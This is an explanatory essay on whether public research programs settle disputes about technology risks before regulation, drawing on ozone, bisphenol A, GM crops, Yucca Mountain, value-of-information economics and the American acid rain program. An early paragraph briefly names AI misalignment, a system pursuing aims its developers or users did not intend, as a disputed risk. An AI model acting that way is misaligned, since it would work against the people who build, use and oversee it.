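# Can public research programs settle disputes about technology risks before regulation?

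## What is a public risk research program, and what would count as settling a dispute?

A public risk research program is research that a government orders on a single hazard, with a set question, its own budget and a duty to report to the people who will decide what to do. Governments tend to start one when a technology is in use or nearly so, people disagree about whether it is dangerous, and ministers or legislators do not want to decide on the evidence they have. Since the 1970s the subjects have included acid rain, the ozone layer, climate change, power lines, mobile phones, the plastics ingredient bisphenol A and genetically modified (GM) crops. Governments usually promise to do the research before making the decision.

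AI misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, is a newer candidate for a public research program. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how likely it is in advanced systems, how much harm it could do, and whether to regulate before those questions are answered.

### What sets a program apart

Governments spend much public money studying hazards without any program in this sense. The United States funded both kinds of research in response to ozone depletion. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their argument that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, trace the two laws that followed. A 1975 act gave the space agency NASA the job of studying the upper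 atmosphere. This research was long-term and fairly basic, done mostly by academics, and had no explicit tie to any decision. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 required the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere in a way that endangers public health or welfare. Scientists could have taken the same measurements under either law, but only the 1977 law obliged anyone to act on a finding of danger. Pielke and Betsill credit that arrangement, more than any particular body of research, for governments' later use of ozone science.

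A program also differs from a review panel, which weighs existing studies but runs none of its own. Bisphenol A has had both. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had judged the chemical safe at current exposures, but the dispute continued in journals and newspapers. According to the *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update*, the FDA then joined the National Toxicology Program and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences in a research consortium called CLARITY-BPA. Its core was a two-year rat study that followed official testing guidelines. University researchers, who did not know which dose each animal had received, looked for further effects in animals raised and dosed the same way. Years later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reassessed the chemical, judging the CLARITY data alongside other evidence. EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health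 related to the presence of bisphenol A (BPA) in foodstuffs* records that the European Commission had told it to evaluate those data.

The rat study on its own would have looked much like ordinary product testing, in which a regulator uses prescribed methods to check whether a substance may be sold. CLARITY was a program because it tried to settle a public dispute by combining that study with the academic research that had kept the dispute going. Product testing is narrower, and its rules limit which objections count, so even a well-run test doesn't answer an ethical objection. The Food Ethics Council (2004), a British charity, complained that regulators had systematically excluded ethical issues from their assessments of GM crops and veterinary drugs, sometimes because officials believed trade agreements required it.

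### Four outcomes, and a separate test for delay

A program settles a dispute if it produces a finding that the main opposing parties accept, or one that decides the policy even though some people still object. The second criterion allows for objections because almost every scientific dispute leaves someone unconvinced.

In the best case, the researchers answer the question and the dispute ends. The international phase-out of CFCs comes close to this, though with complications discussed below.

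Researchers may also answer the question but find that the dispute has shifted to other issues, as surveys of European attitudes to GM food suggest. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, cites polls in which majorities in many countries said they would not buy GM food even if it were known to be safe, environmentally friendly and cheaper. These people worried about the motives of multinational companies, secretive decisions and the future of European farming, so even a flawless safety study would not have changed their minds.

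Research may also leave the question open. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the American government planned to bury nuclear waste, much depended on how fast water seeps through the rock. In Sarewitz's history of the estimates, early field studies in the 1980s put the flow at 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Further work lowered that to between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, which became conventional wisdom over about twelve years. Then outside reviewers pushed the Department of Energy to drill a tunnel. Water 300 metres down contained isotopes from atmospheric bomb tests, so it had seeped there in under fifty years. After twenty years of research, seven outside experts put the range at 1 to 30 millimetres, wider than the original estimate. Attempts to repeat the isotope analysis gave inconsistent results.

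Finally, a government may make its decision before research has answered the question. In July 2002, President George W. Bush signed a resolution that let the department apply for a licence to build at Yucca Mountain, although the seepage question was still open. Governments can also restrict a technology before the evidence is settled. American regulators banned most CFC spray cans in December 1978, when the science of ozone depletion was still unsettled.

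None of these outcomes shows whether the research delayed action. Delay means that a government acted later than it would have without the program, and that this caused losses that can be stated. Establishing this requires separate evidence about what would have happened without the program. A program can settle a dispute but allow ten years of avoidable harm, or settle nothing and cause no delay because the government acted anyway. Whether a delay was worthwhile depends on how much the answer improved the decision, which requires a further calculation.

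The CFC case shows how hard it can be to tell whether research delayed regulation. Research did not delay the ban on CFCs in spray cans, which took effect while the studies continued. Controls on other uses took longer. In October 1980 the EPA proposed an immediate freeze on CFC production, but the presidential election weeks later brought in an administration with little interest in it. Two members of Congress tried to remove the EPA's duty to regulate from the Clean Air Act and leave the agency with research alone. A 1982 report from the National Academy of Sciences, which estimated a somewhat smaller threat than before, helped their case. They failed, and Pielke and Betsill argue that a 1984 lawsuit based on the surviving duty brought the agency back to the subject. Uncertainties in the research gave opponents of controls on refrigerants an argument, but a hostile administration might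 have stalled without one. Critics similarly accused the American acid rain program of the 1980s of delaying controls.

### Questions that no affordable study can answer

Some disputes outlast research because no feasible study could answer the question. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions trans-scientific and defined them as questions that can be asked of science "and yet which cannot be answered by science". They are questions of fact, and a scientist can state them precisely.

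The leading example is low-dose radiation. High-dose experiments had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly public exposure that standard-setters accepted at the time, should raise the rate by 0.15/30, or half of one per cent. Detecting an increase that small by direct experiment would take about eight billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, and still 195 million at the 60 per cent level.

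The experiment needs so many mice because doubling their number doubles the expected number of extra mutations but increases the random scatter in the count only by a factor of the square root of two. Detecting an effect half as large therefore takes four times as many animals. Weinberg considered raising the dose about thirtyfold, which ought to cut the requirement by a factor of roughly 900, to some ten million mice. That is still far too many to be practical, and researchers would also have to extrapolate from mice to people. Indirect experiments hinted that low doses do less harm than proportionality implies, but Weinberg regarded them as only suggestive because they too extrapolated from high doses.

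A related limit applies to accidents that have not happened. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed surgeons who reported operations without a single death. Under their "rule of three", if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure is about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives np ≈ 3 for small p, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can therefore rule out death rates much above 1 per cent, but not lower ones. The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and it applies to future patients only if they resemble the past ones.

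Weinberg quoted an estimated probability of catastrophe of about one in ten million per reactor per year, and imagined checking it by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even if this impractical experiment passed without an accident, the upper bound on the probability would be three in ten million, three times the estimate. Engineers instead estimate the probability by multiplying the known failure rates of components along chains of events. Weinberg distrusted the results partly because nobody can prove that the list of chains is complete.

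Research can still answer some questions about a hazard. Weinberg believed that experiments could establish whether a reactor's emergency cooling works. He contrasted this with the question of whether all the safety rods could ever fail at once, on which qualified experts disagreed. A letter to *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, called for a further distinction between questions that scientific institutions can never answer and those they cannot yet answer with present knowledge. This correction is useful because a program can work on the second kind, since better instruments or a better theory may make an impossible experiment possible.

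A dispute can also ease when research can't answer the question behind it. According to Weinberg, the argument over radiation from normally operating reactors eased because engineers learned to build reactors that released a hundredth or less of what the old standard allowed, and regulators lowered the standard to match. No one had run the mouse experiments needed to measure the risk, but lower emissions made the answer matter less. A government deciding what to fund might therefore consider engineering that reduces a risk as well as research that measures it.

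### When the parties judge the experiment by its result

Even if the experiment is feasible and somebody runs it, the losing side can still say it was badly done. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, built a general argument on that possibility in *Changing Order* (1985) and called it the experimenters' regress. He had followed physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. To learn whether detectable waves reach the earth, a physicist must build a good detector and look. But a good detector is one that gives the right result, and the right result depends on whether the waves are there.

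In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland reported that large aluminium bars, shielded from ordinary vibration, were picking up about seven gravitational-wave signals a day, far more than cosmologists could accept. Feiten writes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that six other experiments found nothing, that Weber criticised all six, and that Weber's own opponents criticised five of them. When Collins asked scientists why they trusted one result over another, some of their reasons had little to do with physics, such as the size of the laboratory, the prestige of the university and even the experimenter's nationality. Collins concluded that arguing over who had done a competent experiment was the same as arguing over whether the waves existed.

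Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the history and philosophy of experiment, thinks the evidence did more to settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lays out the case. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs. They ran Weber's preferred method on their own recordings and still found nothing. They also injected pulses of known energy into their detectors and recovered them, which Weber's method could not do. Weber had made a programming error that created false coincidences, and had reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings turned out to be four hours apart. Collins answers that an artificial pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and that Weber could have held out longer by refusing the comparison. He also denies having called the critics irrational or replication impossible. *Conflicting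 Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* argues that experiment alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but that physicists had good reasons to find one side more credible.

Franklin seems to have the stronger argument about whether the physicists judged well, but Collins's point about calibration is more useful for a risk program. The test with known pulses was persuasive because Weber had agreed to take it. Toxicologists can run an equivalent check by dosing some of the animals with a substance whose effect everybody accepts. If those animals show no effect, the experiment was not sensitive enough to find much. Such a check persuades only people who accepted it before they saw the results.

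People in a commercial dispute are more tempted to refuse than Weber's colleagues were. *Strategic science translation in emerging science* (Racovita and Spök, 2022) compared what industry groups and campaigning organisations published about two contested sets of animal studies in Europe, one on GM food and the other on bisphenol A. Each camp put forward its own interpretation of the results. Manufacturers see a study that finds harm as careless, and campaigners see one that finds no harm as too insensitive to detect it.

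### When more research feeds the quarrel

Sarewitz's objection goes further, because it applies even when the science is good and everyone is honest. Sarewitz argues that nature is complicated enough for competent researchers to assemble different sets of true facts that favour different policies, which is called an "excess of objectivity". More research gives each side more facts to choose from. Scientists also judge evidence by the standards of their own fields, which value different things. After two Berkeley scientists, Ignacio Chapela and David Quist, reported in 2001 that genes from engineered maize had entered native Mexican varieties, a genetic engineer dismissed the paper as worthless because its laboratory technique fell short. An ecologist who studies how genes spread in the wild saw the same flaws but thought half the paper was well supported and important.

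Official bodies can disagree in the same way. EFSA and the International Agency for Research on Cancer reached different conclusions about the weedkiller glyphosate. *Managing value-laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* quotes EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, who found this unsurprising because the two bodies had considered different evidence and used different methods. Deciding which evidence to consider is partly a judgement about which mistakes would be worse.

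Sarewitz uses the 2000 US presidential election to show that facts need not end a dispute. The result depended on a single number, the difference between two vote totals in Florida, which was certified as 537. More than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because machines read them as blank or double-marked. An unofficial newspaper recount later found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for a valid vote. Sarewitz imagines handing the matter to statisticians, engineers and psychologists, and doubts that they could ever have agreed. Courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and the country broadly accepted the winner. Sarewitz concludes that people in environmental disputes should first argue openly about values, and commission research once politics has set the goals. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*,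 makes a similar complaint that technical argument often stands in for a dispute about capitalism or democracy, and shuts out people without credentials.

Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, accept that more research will not end environmental controversies, but think Sarewitz's solution conflicts with his account of the problem. If values are present throughout science, as Sarewitz says, then setting aside a period for debating values brings back the clean division between facts and politics that he had rejected.

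Some disputes do depend on facts, as Sarewitz partly concedes. His claim that every use of facts is selective applies only when cause and effect are not simple or well established, and one purpose of a research program is to establish them. In a footnote, he names ozone as the best candidate for a success, since one family of chemicals was the main cause, which made the science easier. He adds that diplomats were ready to act before the main questions were answered, and that the manufacturer DuPont had found substitutes. Both points are true, but the existence of substitutes does not explain why anyone looked for them. The tunnel at Yucca Mountain improved knowledge, although it made the politics harder. It widened the range of estimates because the earlier, narrow range had probably been wrong.

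Researchers can ask the parties whether a particular dispute depends on facts. A crux is a question whose answer would change the view of somebody in the dispute. For a shopper who would buy GM food if it were proven safe, its safety is a crux that a feeding trial could address, but a shopper who would refuse it anyway has no such crux. Most public disputes include both kinds of people, so the same result can satisfy some opponents without changing the minds of the rest.

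Sarewitz's examples are, unsurprisingly, long and bitter disputes, since those that facts end quickly soon stop being called controversies and few people write their histories. The famous research programs, such as those on acid rain, ozone, power lines and GM crops, have a similar bias. They are useful to study because they left hearings, budgets and final reports, and critics have examined all of these records. But they are not a random sample of the programs governments have run, so the share that ended their disputes can't tell us how often past programs succeeded or how likely the next one is to succeed.

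## When is it worth waiting for research before regulating?

A government that pays for a study before deciding hopes the result will lead to a better decision. Economists call the expected improvement the value of information. They estimate it by comparing how well the decision would turn out, on average, if the government relied on present evidence and if it saw the result first. The difference is the most the study is worth.

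A study has no value for a decision unless some possible result would change that decision. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* describes a health programme that planners expect to save 1,868 years of healthy life. The same money spent elsewhere would save 1,500, so on present evidence they should go ahead. More research would change that choice only if it put a key measure of the programme's effect below 0.07, because the money would then do more good elsewhere. Given the chance of such a result and the loss it would avoid, the study is worth only 59 years of healthy life, and a funder should pay at most $17,800 for it.

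### Keeping a choice open

Information is especially valuable when one of the options can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A government that leaves a forest standing can still clear it after learning more about its value, but it can't reverse the clearing. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the expected gain from keeping that choice open while knowledge improves.

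*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government deciding whether to clear a forest. Preserving the forest permanently yields 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now and clearing it later yields 140. If the two cases are equally likely, committing today to permanent preservation is worth 190 on average. A government that waits to find out can preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, which is worth 230 on average. Clearing the forest today is therefore worthwhile only if it yields more than 230, but an analyst who ignored the chance to learn would require only more than 190.

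Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let θ stand for whatever is uncertain today, and B₀(θ) and B₁(θ) for the later benefits of preserving and of developing. Quasi-option value is then

E[max{B₀(θ), B₁(θ)}] − max{E[B₀(θ)], E[B₁(θ)]},

where E means the average over the possible values of θ. The first term is the average benefit if the government learns θ and then chooses. The second is the benefit if it has to choose on averages alone. The first can never be smaller than the second, and in the forest example the difference is 230 − 190 = 40. If nobody will learn anything about θ, the government has to choose on averages either way and gains nothing by waiting. Questions that Weinberg called trans-scientific are of this kind, so a government has no reason to postpone a decision until scientists answer them.

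### Which mistake is harder to undo?

The same reasoning can favour early regulation or delay, because regulation can be irreversible too. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, compares two kinds of pollution. The first stays in the air for decades. If it turns out to be worse than expected, tightening the rules will not remove what is already there, but if it turns out to be milder, the government can relax the rules. The government should therefore restrict emissions more tightly at the start. The second kind clears quickly, but companies must buy expensive, long-lived equipment to control it. If the equipment proves unnecessary, nobody can recover the money spent on it, so the government should start with weaker rules.

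The case for waiting can be much stronger when the cost of regulating can't be recovered. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998) models a government that can pay an unrecoverable cost to eliminate emissions of a long-lasting pollutant, while the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act as soon as the expected harm from a unit of emissions equals the cost of eliminating it. Uncertainty multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that shrinks as uncertainty grows. If γ is 2, the expected harm has to be twice the cost before the government should act.

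Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that the irreversible cost of policy often outweighs the irreversibility of the damage. This finding comes from particular models and may not hold for a hazard that could suddenly become much worse. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best climate policy if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action.

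### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 0.2 probability of being harmful. If it is, it will do 100 units of damage, spread evenly over 20 years. A regulation that stops all further damage has a one-off cost of 10 units. Without regulation, the expected damage is 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, which is more than the cost of regulating, so a government that had to decide today should regulate.

Now suppose that researchers can find out for certain, but need T years. The government will then regulate only if the technology is harmful, in which case it will already have caused 5T of damage. The expected cost is 0.2 × (10 + 5T) = 2 + T, which is less than 10 if the study takes under 8 years. An instant answer would be worth 8 units, and each year of waiting reduces that value by 1.

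In practice, researchers sometimes miss real hazards. If they miss 30 per cent of them, the government does not regulate the technology in those cases and bears the full cost of 100. The expected cost becomes 0.2 × [0.7 × (10 + 5T) + 0.3 × 100] = 7.4 + 0.7T, and the limit on waiting falls to about 3.7 years.

The government may also be able to impose an interim rule, a restriction that applies while the research runs. Suppose it has a one-off cost of 1 and prevents 80 per cent of the damage. With a perfect study, the expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × (10 + T) = 3 + 0.2T. This is less than the expected cost of waiting without a rule if the study takes longer than 15 months. The formula holds for studies of up to ten years. After that, so little damage is left to prevent that the full regulation is no longer worth its cost, and the government should keep the interim rule instead, for a total expected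 cost of 5.

| Policy | Expected cost | 2-year study | 5-year study | 10-year study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for a perfect study | 2 + T | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Wait for a study that misses 30% of hazards | 7.4 + 0.7T | 8.8 | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| Interim rule and a perfect study | 3 + 0.2T | 3.4 | 4 | 5 |

The example leaves out discounting, which counts future costs for less than present ones. At 5 per cent a year, discounting raises the limit for a perfect study from 8 years to nearly 12, because regulating now means paying the full 10 today while the costs of waiting come later. The example also leaves out false alarms. If researchers wrongly found a harmless technology dangerous 10 per cent of the time, this would add 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 to the expected cost and cut the limit from 8 years to 7.2. Research can also move expert opinion away from the truth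 for a time, which is known as negative learning.

Catastrophic loss is the most serious omission. The averages would hardly change if all 100 units of damage might fall in a single year, but a society may not recover from such a loss. Pindyck also warns that damage can be barely noticeable until pollution crosses a threshold, and that nobody may know where the threshold is. A few years without noticeable damage while the study runs would then be weak evidence of safety.

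### What delay does to a good study

Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) made a more detailed calculation of this kind in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, using a hypothetical chemical in a population of 350 million. A quick toxicity test takes one year and costs $5,000, while a thorough one takes five years and costs $5 million but leaves much less uncertainty.

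In the scenario where regulators know little about a deadly effect, the thorough test would be worth $11.3 billion if its results arrived at once, and the quick test $9.8 billion. But the thorough test takes five years, and that delay costs $13.5 billion in illness and death that earlier controls would have prevented. The quick test's one-year delay costs $2.9 billion. The quick test is therefore worth about $7 billion, while the thorough test leaves society $2.3 billion worse off than if the regulator had acted on existing evidence. Even perfect information would be a net loss if it took five years. The thorough test did slightly better in a scenario where regulators knew more at the start, because they had less reason to restrict the chemical immediately and so lost less by waiting.

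Those figures are for a regulator who weighs costs against benefits and can act on whatever evidence exists. Hagiwara and colleagues also modelled a regulator who can't act until the evidence shows, with high confidence, that the risk exceeds a fixed limit. For this regulator, a test never looks worse than no test, however long it takes, because without it nothing would happen. The same thing happens in the worked example if the alternative to a study is doing nothing, at a cost of 20, instead of regulating, at a cost of 10. Waiting for a perfect study then looks worthwhile for up to 18 years instead of 8. A law that demands proof before action can therefore make a study look worthwhile even when it is very slow.

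The EPA, where several of these researchers worked, has since used the method to compare a five-day animal study of gene activity with the traditional two-year rodent study. *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* reports that the five-day study was the better choice in most scenarios because it allowed earlier decisions. The agency was judging its own product, but the simpler arithmetic shows the same effect of delay.

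### Conditions for waiting

Waiting makes sense if a plausible result would change the decision, the result will arrive while the decision still matters, and the damage in the meantime is small or reversible. Health authorities face a similar choice when they assess new treatments. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* distinguishes approving a treatment while researchers collect more data from withholding the decision until they have finished. Withholding may be the only option if approval would be hard to reverse or would make further research harder.

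Sometimes researchers can learn about a technology only by watching people use it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher instead assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land in their model. If use is the only source of evidence, a complete ban preserves the option of allowing the technology later but produces no evidence to inform that decision.

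*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company, such as an AI developer, decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The company has a stronger incentive to expand than society does, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain. It may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping the technology's scale and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, that is because it has learned something discouraging or expects to, and society benefits from its caution. The result supports an adjustable interim rule, but it assumes that the regulator can measure scale and enforce a hard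 limit, and it doesn't settle whether AI policy in general should wait for evidence.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The worked example also assumes that regulation costs the same whenever it comes. But David Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology's course only early on, when they don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive because, according to the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, people have built applications and institutions around it. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma.

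If the cost of regulation in the example rises by 1 unit a year, the expected cost of waiting for a perfect study becomes 0.2 × (10 + T + 5T) = 2 + 1.2T, and the limit falls from 8 years to 6 years and 8 months. The change is modest because the government incurs the extra cost only if the technology is harmful. Entrenchment matters far more if it makes regulation politically impossible. If that happens after five years, a perfect study finished in the sixth is useless. Collingridge's remedy was to focus less on predicting a technology's effects and more on keeping decisions reversible and easy to correct.

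### Telling prudence from stalling

Officials who want to avoid regulating can give the same reasons for more research as officials who want to get the decision right. The terms on which they commission the research are better evidence of their motives than those reasons.

The lack of a deadline is a warning sign. The case for waiting in the worked example depends entirely on T, so a government that won't set a date can't claim that the study will be quick enough to be worth waiting for. A deadline is stronger if the law also specifies what happens if the research hasn't produced an answer by then.

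It is also suspicious if officials won't say what result would make them act. There may be no such result, in which case the research can't improve the decision. In Hagiwara and colleagues' model, the stricter of the two regulators would act if the lifetime risk of death exceeded one in ten million. The American ozone law of 1977 set a vaguer trigger, but it still obliged the EPA to act.

It also matters who sponsors the research, because companies that opposed regulation before anyone suggested a study gain from the delay whatever the researchers find. Their sponsorship alone is weak evidence that the study is meant to delay regulation, since opponents may sincerely expect the results to vindicate them, and governments often make manufacturers pay for safety tests. The evidence is stronger if the sponsors also chose the research question and the timetable.

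Finally, comparable countries may have acted sooner on the same evidence. Their experience is often the best available guide to what would have happened without the research program. But a country that makes none of a product gives up much less by banning it, so an early ban abroad doesn't prove that waiting was wrong.

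## Did the American acid rain and climate programs settle anything, or did they postpone action?

In June 1980 Congress ordered ten years of research on acid rain, and in October 1990 it passed a law to control acid rain. The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which ran the research, cost about half a billion dollars. Its fixed term is evidence that it was more than a way to delay action. But the act that created the program, unlike the ozone law of 1977, did not specify a finding that would require anyone to cut pollution.

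Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, mostly from coal-burning power plants, and nitrogen oxides, largely from vehicles, turn into acids in the atmosphere. Scientists suspected old power plants in the Midwest of damaging lakes hundreds of miles away in New York, New England and eastern Canada, so the states that wanted controls were mostly not the ones that would have to pay for them.

### Why Congress settled for research

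In August 1980 the United States and Canada also agreed to negotiate a treaty on cross-border air pollution. Courtney Riordan, an EPA scientist who took part in the talks and later managed a large part of NAPAP's research, explains in *Acid Deposition* how they failed.

Scientists on both sides accepted that sulphur from the air had acidified a few hundred American lakes and about a hundred Canadian ones. They disagreed about the thousands of lakes that nobody had studied. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from the known lakes, arguing that soils and rock were similar across the region. The Americans replied that soils varied too much and that fumes from local smelters had affected many of the known lakes.

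The Canadians also proposed limiting sulphate in rain and snow to 20 kilograms per hectare a year, because they had found no acid lakes below that level. The Americans pointed to Scandinavian lakes that seemed to be acid at only 10 kilograms, and preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acid at each level from 10 to 40. The American evidence suggested that the Canadian limit might be too weak, but because the two sides disagreed, they set no limit, and the talks broke down in 1982.

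Congress was deadlocked too. President Reagan and members from coal states opposed new controls, which they said could cost $4 billion a year for 20 years. They first wanted to see what a 27 per cent fall in sulphur emissions between 1974 and 1980 had achieved. Members who favoured controls accepted more research on three conditions: opponents had to show why each gap in knowledge mattered to the decision, the research had to be likely to make real progress within five to ten years, and the government had to pay for it. Reagan and his supporters in Congress assumed that widespread new damage was unlikely in that time.

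### How NAPAP worked

Twelve federal agencies belonged to the task force that ran the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), and five of them paid for nearly all the research. According to *Acid Rain* (1987), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, yearly spending rose from $17 million in 1982 to about $86 million in 1987. The EPA contributed about 60 per cent of the total. Seven task groups covered topics from emissions to damaged buildings. Their leaders answered to their own agencies as well as to NAPAP, and NAPAP's director could urge an agency to pay for a project but couldn't require it to.

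After the deadlock, much of the new money went to research on the disputed points. In 1984 researchers began a survey of lakes and streams, choosing a sample that would also represent the lakes they did not visit. Others used models and soil data from 145 watersheds to predict how lakes would respond to different amounts of acid, then tested the models by applying artificial acid rain in the field. Forest researchers exposed seedlings to acid and ozone.

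In *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*, Anthony Janetos, who joined the EPA's acid rain staff in the mid-1980s, argues that the ecological fieldwork came too late. He recalls that the program followed pollution in order, from the chimney through the atmosphere to the lake, and spent most of its money on the atmosphere, although people were worried about the lakes and forests. Ecological fieldwork also takes longer than atmospheric research, so it should have started at least as early.

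Individual projects had careful outside review. *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface* (Peterson and Shriner, 2004) describes a 104-page report from the forest program that went to 17 reviewers, whose comments received a 60-page reply. But nobody outside the government reviewed the whole program. NAPAP negotiated with the National Academy of Sciences over a standing committee, but an Academy official told GAO that the talks collapsed because the director wanted to control the committee's membership and agenda. NAPAP officials said the Academy was slow and some of its members had already called for pollution controls. When GAO recommended that NAPAP reconsider, its governing council declined, saying such reviews took too long and outside experts already checked its major reports.

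### What the research found

The fullest short account of the results is *Acid Rain*, an article from early 1990 by a participant in the dispute, the geochemist J. Laurence Kulp. He had been a vice president of the timber company Weyerhaeuser before becoming NAPAP's director of research in 1985. The article summarised the science and argued against the bill then before Congress.

The survey found fewer acid lakes than many people had feared. In the Adirondack mountains of New York, the worst-affected region, 2 per cent of the lake area had a pH below 5, a level at which few fish species can survive. (A lower pH means more acid.) But 10 per cent had a pH below 6, which roughly matched the share with poor fish populations. The apparent damage was therefore five times greater with the higher threshold. The result also changed when lakes were counted instead of area. Reason's *No Pap* (1990)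 reported that 4 per cent of the lakes sampled were acidic, and that industrial pollution had caused most of the acidification. Kulp expected little change over the next 50 years if emissions stayed the same.

Acid rain did no measurable harm to crops, even in experiments with ten times the acidity of rain in the eastern states, and its nitrogen fertilised them. Researchers found no regional decline in forests that they could blame on acid rain, except possibly among red spruce high in the northern Appalachians, where it may have made trees more vulnerable to frost. The crop result was stronger because researchers could follow a crop plant through its whole growing season, whereas they had exposed tree seedlings for at most three seasons and had to guess at the effect on mature trees.

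NAPAP never produced a reliable estimate of damage to buildings and other materials. A 1985 draft put it at between $0.7 billion and $6.7 billion a year, but outside reviewers rejected the equations used. Janetos adds that the researchers had studied how fast paint and metal deteriorate, but not what leads people to repaint or replace them.

Kulp reported lung effects in people who breathed acid particles at more than 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre, while average regional levels were between 1 and 10. He called for more research but thought the effect was probably not very significant. Much of NAPAP's own health work was on whether acid water might leach metals from water pipes, a danger that turned out to be largely hypothetical. The program established that fine sulphate particles caused about 70 per cent of the haze in the eastern states. It treated the haze as a visibility problem,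 although people were also breathing the particles.

### Late reports and missing economics

NAPAP had promised policymakers assessments that would bring the research together, due in 1985, 1987 and 1989. By the time GAO finished its review in early 1987, the program had spent $6.7 million on them and published none. Its annual reports to Congress were also 5 to 13 months late after the first one, and 59 officials from 12 agencies had reviewed one of them. None of the annual reports contained a policy recommendation. In 1986, the EPA's administrator told a Senate committee that the science was still too uncertain to decide on controls.

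Some staff believed the first assessment could have come out on time. But the newly appointed Kulp judged that the draft had too many gaps and assumptions, and decided to rework it. The governing council broke up the group that had written it and gave the task to Kulp. He had few staff, checked every chapter in detail and travelled on 153 days of the first year. The release date slipped from spring 1986 to October, then to the end of the year, and then to June 1987.

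Economic research suffered as well. The 1980 act required a study of what acid rain cost the country, and NAPAP had been spending about $300,000 a year on it, less than half of one per cent of its budget at the time. The economists' appointments lapsed and nobody replaced them. Kulp's reason was that economists couldn't price damage that scientists had not yet measured, and the outside reviewers' criticism of the materials estimate gave him some support. GAO thought the economic and scientific work should proceed together, because rough economic estimates could show which scientific questions mattered most. GAO had the better argument, since even a crude comparison of possible benefits might have shown that health deserved more attention.

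### The dispute over the interim assessment

The assessment finally appeared in September 1987, in four volumes. According to *Science* magazine's report, *Federal report on acid rain draws criticism*, the assessment's executive summary left the impression that there was "not much to worry about". The summary found little or no effect on crops and forests, only a few acidified lakes, and no prospect of a sudden worsening.

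Canada's environment minister said the interim assessment's conclusions were out of step with current research, and environmental groups called it a political statement by the Reagan administration, according to *NAPAP releases interim assessment*. In *Canada critiques NAPAP interim assessment report*, the Canadian government's atmospheric scientists identified five main conclusions in the summary, including that acid rain's effects were neither widespread nor serious, and argued that all five misrepresented the volumes they summarized. Riordan, writing from inside the program, also found that the summary differed from the scientific chapters in substance and tone. Kulp resigned as director, and *Fresh look at acid rain* reports that the next director promised a new summary and had orders to compare the costs and benefits of several ways of controlling emissions.

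Kulp's 1990 article defended the same conclusions without answering these critics by name. Kulp argued that the damage was modest and not getting worse, so the country could wait for cleaner coal technology. He estimated that restoring every fishless acid lake in the Adirondacks would be worth between $1 million and $13 million to anglers, and similar repairs nationwide no more than about $100 million. The bill before Congress would cost $4 billion to $7 billion a year. Kulp proposed stricter standards for new power plants and a rule that old ones meet tighter limits after 40 years of service, which he said would cost almost nothing because owners would be replacing or rebuilding the plants anyway.

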